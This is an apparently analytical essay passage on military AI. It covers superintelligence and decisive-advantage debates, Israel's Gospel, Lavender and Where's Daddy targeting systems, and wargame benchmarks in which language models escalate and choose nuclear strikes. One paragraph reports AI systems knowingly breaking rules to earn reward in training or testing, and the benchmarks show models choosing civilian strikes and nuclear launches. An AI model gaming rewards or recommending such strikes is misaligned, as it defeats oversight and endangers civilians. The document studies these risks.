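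Suppose a detector lists 100 trucks as targets, and ten of them are carrying civilians. A general model reviews the list and flags 17 trucks for a closer look, including eight of the ten. If officers check the flagged trucks correctly, the number of trucks carrying civilians still on the list falls from ten to two, and nine of the checks are unnecessary. But if officers also stop checking the trucks that the model did not flag, the remaining two are in more danger than before.

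Mishra and colleagues expect AI to reduce mistaken identification and unintended harm to civilians. They describe systems that analyse patterns of movement, detect civilians passing through an area, recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an attack when they find a risk. But their claim covers deep learning in general, and a narrow system can also learn to recognise a red cross. A general-purpose model should do better with warning signs that no developer anticipated, such as a bed sheet hung from a window or a message that an aid convoy has changed its route.

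The evidence for this benefit is thin. The WARBENCH results suggest that large models can apply the law of war to a described situation, but the tests did not measure whether a model would catch a detector's mistakes. Small models for field use did much worse, so such a legal check probably belongs at a headquarters, before anyone launches a weapon.

AI systems have also knowingly broken rules to earn a reward in training or testing, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Johansson and Riihonen saw a milder problem in Copilot. It usually raised ethical concerns without prompting, but when they asked about surveillance, without trying to get round its safeguards, it suggested monitoring private communications indiscriminately.

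Rendall and colleagues also consider whether more advanced AI would judge better than people, because fear, anger and mental limits would affect it less. They cite an opposing argument from the strategist Kenneth Payne, who says that machines built on pattern recognition are poor at empathy and at understanding what a situation means to those in it. In Payne's view, an AI programmed to assume that everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Payne made that argument in 2018, before large language models were in wide use, and today's models do not reason from a fixed assumption like that. It is unknown whether they would judge a nuclear crisis better than officials did, and a test would be difficult to design.

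### What a decisive military advantage would require

The most ambitious argument for general models is about systems that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable people at nearly all cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Claims like these underlie proposals for a state-run AGI project.

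*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out three conditions that must hold for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear powers could no longer resist or deter its holder. The gain in military capability must come very suddenly, rivals must be unable to stop the project before it succeeds, and the system must defeat nuclear retaliation. The paper assumes these conditions for the sake of argument, to show that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even if its supporters were right about the military advantage.

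If military gains came gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, but a sudden leap could leave them behind. Such a leap is most likely if AI greatly speeds up AI research, so that each system helps to build a better one. If a country had a six-month lead and its AI made research ten times faster, it would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival reached the same starting point. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process may already be visible, since AI engineers now rely heavily on coding agents.

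Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a state could dominate a rival by being one step ahead in AI. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. A gap that wide is hard to open, because followers can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the model outright. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined major state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a leader could pull away if AI discovered much better training methods and the gains did not shrink with each round.

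A leap in AI would not automatically produce a leap in military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and think it unlikely that AI will quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends on having large numbers of important weapons, so a country with brilliant drone designs must still build the drones. Robotics has progressed more slowly than software, which makes a sudden jump in production less likely.

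**Rivals who cannot interfere.** Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to hide. Rivals could then try theft, sabotage, cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues think rivals might hold back from an attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because the countries at the forefront, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Theft is the likelier threat to the leading country's advantage, because it costs far less than an attack and is much less dangerous.

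**Defeating nuclear retaliation.** Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying every weapon that might be fired back. AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, disable the command systems that control them, or build a defence that stops every missile.

To destroy a whole fleet of missile submarines, an attacker needs an extremely high chance of success against each one. Suppose a country has ten at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each. If the chances are independent, the probability of sinking all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per submarine it rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves roughly one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives to destroy cities. To be 99 per cent sure of sinking them all, the attacker would need a success rate of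 99.9 per cent against each. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a breakthrough in sensors could expose every submarine at once, and a good decoy could fool every sensor.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not solve this problem, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. The defender can also use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even an attacker with enormous economic and conventional military advantages therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

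Fearon's argument is strongest if defenders have time to adapt, and they might not. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, while modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the new submarines would face sensors that their designers had not expected until long after the boats retired. In this hypothetical scenario, faster research would also help the defender, but a navy can change its software and decoys much faster than its hulls.

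Some writers say that people cannot judge what a superintelligence could do, just as gorillas could not have foreseen how humans would defeat them. This is a fair reason to avoid certainty, but it does not show that a disarming strike is possible or help a government tell how likely one is.

Of the three conditions, defeating nuclear retaliation looks the hardest to meet. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, notes that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, so a government could attack because it mistakenly fears that a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

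### Limited wars and political will

Most wars are limited. A government commits part of its resources to a particular political aim, and it may stop when the losses and expense exceed what the aim is worth. The United States had far better military technology than the Taliban, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021 as American forces left. A modern language model might have improved American logistics or intelligence in Afghanistan, but it would not have determined how long American voters and politicians were willing to keep fighting.

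Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that war is a destructive form of bargaining, and that AI can make killing easier without removing the need to decide what is worth killing and dying for. Lindsay expects humans to keep making those judgments about goals and values. Lindsay's much more doubtful claim is that the chance of AGI appearing even by 2041 is roughly zero. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many researchers have since moved their estimates earlier. The argument about war does not depend on when AGI arrives, because even a superhuman planner would need someone to set the war's goals.

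This reply applies mostly to today's models and their near successors, and it is a reason for governments to expect less military benefit from better planning and analysis. It is much weaker against a future system that could disarm a nuclear power, because its owner might get its way by threat alone. Even then, governing the population after a surrender would be harder than forcing its government to surrender.

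### Slow adoption

New technology often brings little benefit until organisations change how they work. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The bigger gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may be at a similar stage. By their rough estimate, AI chips in the United States could in a single day generate several times the text of all the books ever written, yet as of February 2026 nobody had found a way to turn output on that scale into a fundamental change in national power. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared AI to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut, and told them that its military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

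The Department of War agrees. Its strategy calls for redesigning procedures as if current AI had existed when people first wrote them, and for the services to develop new ways of fighting alongside the technology. A large bureaucracy may not be able to do this quickly. Even if a new model arrives within 30 days, officers need longer than that to learn when to trust it.

This is a strong reply to large claims about today's models. Future systems might weaken it, because an AGI could help to redesign the organisation, write training courses and answer each soldier's questions. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' view that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Better advice does not immediately enlarge a shipyard, so adoption would probably continue to slow the use of AI in physical weapons for longer than in cyber operations or planning.

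### Several superhuman narrow systems

Katzke and Futerman raise the possibility that several narrow systems, each superhuman at its own task, could bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI. The same might be true of military benefits. One system could search for submarines, another guide interceptors and a third design materials for aircraft, and none would need unrelated skills such as writing memos or understanding the law. This argument is about the future, since narrow systems at that level do not yet cover most military work.

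Pruet and colleagues unintentionally give some support to the view that narrow systems could be enough. They conclude from the period that ended with AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2016, that deep learning will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. If that is right, an army could get superhuman performance on any well-defined task without a general model. But much of what an army does has no clear score. Engineers can count the submarines a system finds in trials, but they can't easily score a plan for ending a war. Somebody must also notice when the enemy does something that none of the narrow systems covers.

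General models may also help build narrow ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that general AI could advance narrow military systems by speeding up science as a whole. An army might then fight mostly with specialised systems and still depend on the company or government that controls the general model used to design them.

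## The case that use matters more than the type of model

Some writers on military AI think the debate over narrow and general models is misplaced, because harm depends on the job an army gives a system, how long people have to check its output, and when the rules allow them to attack. Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024), in *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them*, argue that no technology poses a risk apart from the people and institutions around it. They expect a language model to favour escalation or restraint depending on how its makers train or instruct it. The technology journalist Brian Merchant made a similar point about simpler software, telling +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that "the problem isn't with the AI" but with what it lets militaries do.

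Merchant was talking about the software that Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Three of the systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, are the best-documented case of large-scale harm linked to military AI, and none of them is a foundation model.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures to attack. It combines large amounts of surveillance data and points analysts to places that may be linked to an armed group. Drawing on media reports, Human Rights Watch (2024) says its targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army hits to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in May 2021 the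 machine produced 100 in one day. Those figures count proposed targets, not air strikes (*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, 2026). By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said it was using AI to select many of them.

Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Most public knowledge of it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His article *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that the program gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, engineers give the program data on people whom the army already considers militants, along with unlabelled data on everyone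 else. The program finds traits that the labelled people share and then searches for those traits in the rest of the population.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such traits, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address, which people in a war zone do for ordinary reasons. The result also depends on who is counted as a known militant. A source who worked with Lavender's training team told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the program more likely to mark civilians.

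Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, according to Abraham's sources. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred identifications by hand and found 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying evidence. If the error rate was the same across the list, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly.

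It probably was not the same, because the threshold kept changing. One officer said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. Because the population is so large, the system would wrongly mark 3,700 people if it were wrong about only 0.16 per cent of the residents who are not militants. If a lower threshold raised that share to 1 per cent, it would wrongly add about 19,000 more people to the list. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) notes that pre-war estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 members, fewer than the 37,000 on the list, though the list also covered the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

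An officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could catch the system's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked the wrong man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 people in about 206 hours.

Where's Daddy tracked the phones of marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered a family home. The officers said the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easiest to find there. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but considers phone location too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular house. B. said that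 in most of Lavender's mistakes, a militant had passed his phone on to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home with their family.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say reports of automatic target selection are completely false. In an account last updated in October 2026, they describe Gospel as a tool that suggests where analysts should look, and Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They say an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, and an intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians and decides whether to strike. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

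That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", though the lecturer added that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

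The IDF describe their rules for review, while Abraham's sources describe what they did, and tired officers can ignore good rules. But the two accounts also directly contradict each other, because the officers say the army itself dropped the requirement to check the evidence. There is good evidence that Israel built a system to score people, but the figures of 37,000 people, 10 per cent and 20 seconds depend on a few anonymous witnesses, and no outsider has audited the error rate. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used the tools, so outsiders cannot say how many deaths the tools contributed to.

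### How much the rules mattered

Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. At one point the limit fell to five, and B. complained that this made attacks very difficult. The IDF deny setting limits by category and say they assess every strike individually.

If the officers are right, the limit affected the number of deaths far more than Lavender's accuracy did. For example, if the military made 1,000 strikes on marked people, with 10 per cent of them wrongly marked and up to 15 bystander deaths allowed per strike, it could kill 15,000 bystanders and 100 wrongly marked people within those rules. A perfect classifier would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and spare up to 1,600 people. Lowering the limit to five would spare up to 10,000. These figures are maximums, not estimates of actual deaths.

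A simple count can be as dangerous as machine learning. Turkish state broadcaster TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* summarises a Washington Post investigation into software that helped officers decide whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software compared the number of active phones with the estimated population and approved the bombing if less than 25 per cent of the population seemed to be there. It ignored switched-off phones and children without phones. Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million mobile subscriptions, or 45 for every 100 residents. If the software used raw phone counts and half the phones had no power, a neighbourhood that nobody had left would show only 23 phones per 100 people, and the software would have approved bombing it.

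The technology still mattered. In earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes. There were a few dozen of them, so staff could build the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that up to 20 people used to spend a day or more reviewing a single air strike. If 20 people spent one day on each strike, 1,000 strikes would take 20,000 working days. The army could not have carried out its new policy without automation, though any program that ranked people quickly enough would have worked.

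Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, put more of the blame on the software. In an interview with netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they argue that using a system like Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, whereas Lavender creates a presumption that someone is a target from traits that may be innocent. Better review would catch some of the resulting mistakes, but it would not make those traits good evidence. This criticism concerns how the army defined the task, and it would apply equally to a language model that scored people on the same data.

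### What a human check is worth

People tend to trust a computer's output too much, which researchers call automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated output even when other information contradicted it. Mimran said that some officers may be lazy, while others are afraid to go against the machine and be wrong. Pressure from superiors makes this worse. B. recalled them shouting for more targets.

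B. nevertheless defended Lavender, saying that a statistical method deserved more trust than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. That may be true of a grieving soldier working alone, but Lavender replaced a slower process in which several people had to agree.

The presence of a person is therefore weak evidence that a process is safe. A better measure is the share of the machine's mistakes that the person catches. An army could measure this by slipping known mistakes into the officers' queue. If officers check only that the target is a man, the share may be close to zero.

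### How an error passes from one model to another

General commercial AI was also part of the process. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press article based on internal company data, reported that the Israeli military's use of the two companies' AI rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack. An intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and voice messages, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. The data show heavy use of OpenAI models and of transcription and translation tools, but not which model did which job, so specialised software may have translated some intercepts. Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied AI for the war but denied that the military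 had used it to harm people in Gaza, according to The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*.

One officer described a mistranslation that could have put people on a target list. In Arabic, the word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade is also the word for "payment". The software used the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first. The officer happened to be there and caught it.

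Without that piece of luck, a shopkeeper's call to a customer about a payment might have been transcribed as a call about a weapon. An analyst searching for weapons terms would find the transcript and add it to the shopkeeper's file. Lavender's scores are based partly on intercepted calls, so the shopkeeper's score could rise above the threshold. The officer reviewing the file would see who had called whom and when, but would have to take an extra step to read the transcript or hear the recording. In a 20-second review, the officer might confirm only that the shopkeeper was a man. Where's Daddy would then send an alert when the shopkeeper's phone reached home.

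Each of these steps can look like new evidence when it only repeats the original error. If two unrelated sources each wrongly implicate 5 per cent of innocent people, only 0.25 per cent will be implicated by both. If the second source relies on the first one's transcript, the figure stays near 5 per cent.

The military says that an Arabic speaker must review any translated call used to identify a target. In the "payment" case, someone reviewed the translation but missed the mistake. An officer also found a spreadsheet titled "finals", which listed the names of at least 1,000 school students, in the files of several people. The spreadsheet was an exam list, and the only incriminating evidence against those people.

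Outsiders can rarely tell which step led to a mistaken strike. In November 2023 an Israeli air strike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three sisters and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike told the Associated Press it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer thought AI had probably identified a house, and that the error could have come at any point. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and refused to say whether AI had helped to choose the target.

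### Autonomous weapons and the barriers to conflict

An autonomous weapon can remove even the 20-second check. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should judge systems by their behavior rather than by labels such as "autonomous" or "general intelligence". It proposes closer oversight of any system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without a person supervising. Its list of real systems includes Lavender; Defense Llama, which Scale AI built on a language model; and Lancet, a Russian drone that reportedly uses AI to find a target and crashes into it.

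They worry that wide access to such weapons will make conflict more likely. A government that sends drones instead of soldiers risks less political backlash for starting a fight. A machine patrolling a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. Officials who don't know how good a rival's weapons are may overestimate them and spend heavily to keep up, and may even look for a war in which to test their own. A weapon can also fail in places its training covered if engineers tuned and tested it only elsewhere, such as in temperate Europe.

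Jensen and colleagues are less worried about AI in general. They point to a wargame by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, that varied what players knew about a nuclear-armed rival's AI. This knowledge made no statistically significant difference to how players rated the risk of escalation. At one point players sent more surveillance into the rival's region but used diplomacy to show that their intentions were peaceful. People made all the decisions in the game, so it is poor evidence about weapons that open fire by themselves. Jensen and colleagues accept that full autonomy would increase the risk dramatically.

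Treaties could limit autonomous weapons, but inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do, whether it is narrow or general. Fujimoto and Benz expect verification to become harder as companies add frontier models to existing weapons and command software.

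### Why the type of model may still matter

People who think the type of model matters can accept that Israel's rules did more harm than its software's errors. They argue that general models make such rules harder to enforce and careless uses easier to copy.

General models are harder to test, because the traditional safety engineering that Khlaaf and West defend starts from a specific use, which a general model lacks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that brittleness is a particular problem as systems become more advanced and take on more functions. Lavender had one job, marking people as suspected militants, so staff could check a few hundred of its marks and count the mistakes. Yet the army found that one mark in ten was wrong and used the system anyway, so a test protects people only if someone has set a limit on errors beforehand and is willing to enforce it.

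General models also spread more easily. Few armies have the surveillance data that Lavender needed, but any customer with a cloud account can rent a translation model. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

Armies put narrow civilian tools to unplanned uses too. +972 Magazine describes Israeli troops using Google's photo software to identify people in Gaza, though a Google engineer said that the company had trained it on family photographs. But that software can only match faces. A general model that translates intercepts can also summarise suspects' files, without new training or a purchase that might prompt a review. It could also write a fluent explanation of why each person belongs on the list. An officer might find that explanation useful if given a day to check the evidence, but might simply believe it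 if given 20 seconds.

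## Whether foundation models make more dangerous decisions

The harm a fluent recommendation can do depends partly on what general models tend to recommend. Since 2024, researchers have tested these tendencies by putting models in charge of states in a simulated crisis and counting the threats, strikes and concessions they choose.

Much of this work builds on a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They had five language models play invented nations through a 14-day crisis, with 27 possible actions that ranged from opening negotiations to starting a war. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Fujimoto and Benz point out that violent actions were still less common than peaceful ones and that nuclear strikes were rare. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that GPT-4-Base escalated most.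 It was the only one of the five without reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that rewards answers people prefer. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers have reused the study's design.

### Choosing what to strike

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts Rivera's code to study targeting. In each simulation, one model runs six unnamed states in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every state picks three actions from a menu of 30. Five are strikes on military targets, and five are strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Another five are strikes on a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. These last five break the principle of distinction, which forbids armies from targeting civilians or civilian objects.

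Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, with the war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The gap in civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically reliable, but GPT-4o's count does not differ reliably from either. The models did not differ reliably in dual-use strikes, and the region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes. Drinkall also assigned each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks of the same kind. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The models chose more harmful strikes as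 the war went on, with average expected casualties per strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

If every state used all three of its actions each turn, a simulation would contain 252 actions, and choosing them at random would hit civilian targets 42 times on average. Even LLaMA-3.1 did so fewer than four times, which suggests that the models strongly but not reliably avoid such targets. Half of the available actions were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged aggression.

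A few lines of ordinary software could have prevented all the civilian strikes, because the menu labelled the targets. In a real war, an army has to find out whether a building is a hospital and whether anyone is firing from it. Drinkall's test doesn't measure how well a model would do that.

### Nuclear crises between two models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

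Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as verbal descriptions without numbers. To imitate the confusion of war, the software sometimes made a nuclear-level action one to three steps more forceful than the one chosen. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

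At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

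The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was, because both of its all-out wars resulted from the accident rule. In one of them, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical strikes limited to military targets just before the deadline. The software turned that order into all-out war. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to deliberately choose all-out war, and it did so once.

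GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious.

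The models were also poor at ending a crisis. None of them chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

But the rules of the game reward escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory wins. A side that makes a concession therefore loses territory almost automatically, as GPT-5.2 did when it held back. In a real crisis, a small concession can end the danger for both sides, as when the United States agreed to withdraw missiles from Turkey in 1962. Payne's results show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it, but they are much weaker evidence of what the models would advise where restraint could lead to a better outcome.

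### The same question asked five times

In 2024, Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds argued that a model's leaning towards escalation would depend on how people train and instruct it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, including some at Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama, later ran a much larger test of this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). It used separate multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no score to win. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop others from building them. The researchers inserted different countries and extra sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

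In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, and the other models chose it in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of both non-escalation, at 58 per cent, and nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

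The models often gave inconsistent answers. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation. Allowing less variation would make the answers more uniform, but not necessarily better.

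This instability is a disadvantage compared with narrow software. An object detector normally gives the same output for the same image, so an army can study its mistakes and learn when to expect them. An officer who gets a moderate answer from a language model doesn't know whether it will recommend using nuclear weapons to the next officer who asks the same question.

The answers also depended on the country. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

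A model's restraint on one subject did not always extend to others. Nearly every answer opposed building nuclear weapons, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave peaceful answers in a crisis, rejected cooperation on arms control about 70 per cent of the time.

### Comparisons with people

None of those three studies included human players, so none can show whether a model adds risk compared with the officers it would advise.

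In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary, and the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario. Those models are now several generations old.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of graduate students at American universities in four exercises. These covered the Middle East, the Arctic, an American wildfire and tensions over Taiwan. Each group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. The models got the same briefings and lists. Every exercise except the wildfire had a second round.

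In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, with Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the closest. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Picking at random from the options in that round would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models predicted the students' choices no better than guessing.

That doesn't make the models more dangerous. Students and models both chose harsher actions in the second round, though the students' escalation was moderate compared with the models'. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated most, while ChatGPT 5.2 changed little. The first round contained only 63 human decisions, too few to show how often two groups of students would have disagreed. Those decisions also came from students on a course rather than generals or ministers. The comparison suggests that people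 also escalate over time, and that the size of the difference between people and models depends on the model.

### How much the test decides the result

GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games. In a third test, the model launched a nuclear strike in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition.

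That test comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). A model advises Alpha, a fictional country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, its rival cannot retaliate, and a launch wins immediately. In the instructions, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and civilians are never mentioned. Touchent ran nine models 30 times each in four languages, with Alpha losing badly, level with its rival or already well ahead.

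GPT-5.2 nearly always launched, even when Alpha was going to win. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of the English runs when Alpha was losing, but never when Alpha was level or ahead. When Alpha was level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was ahead, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead, but the five non-Claude models that launched in nearly all conditions showed no such difference between languages.

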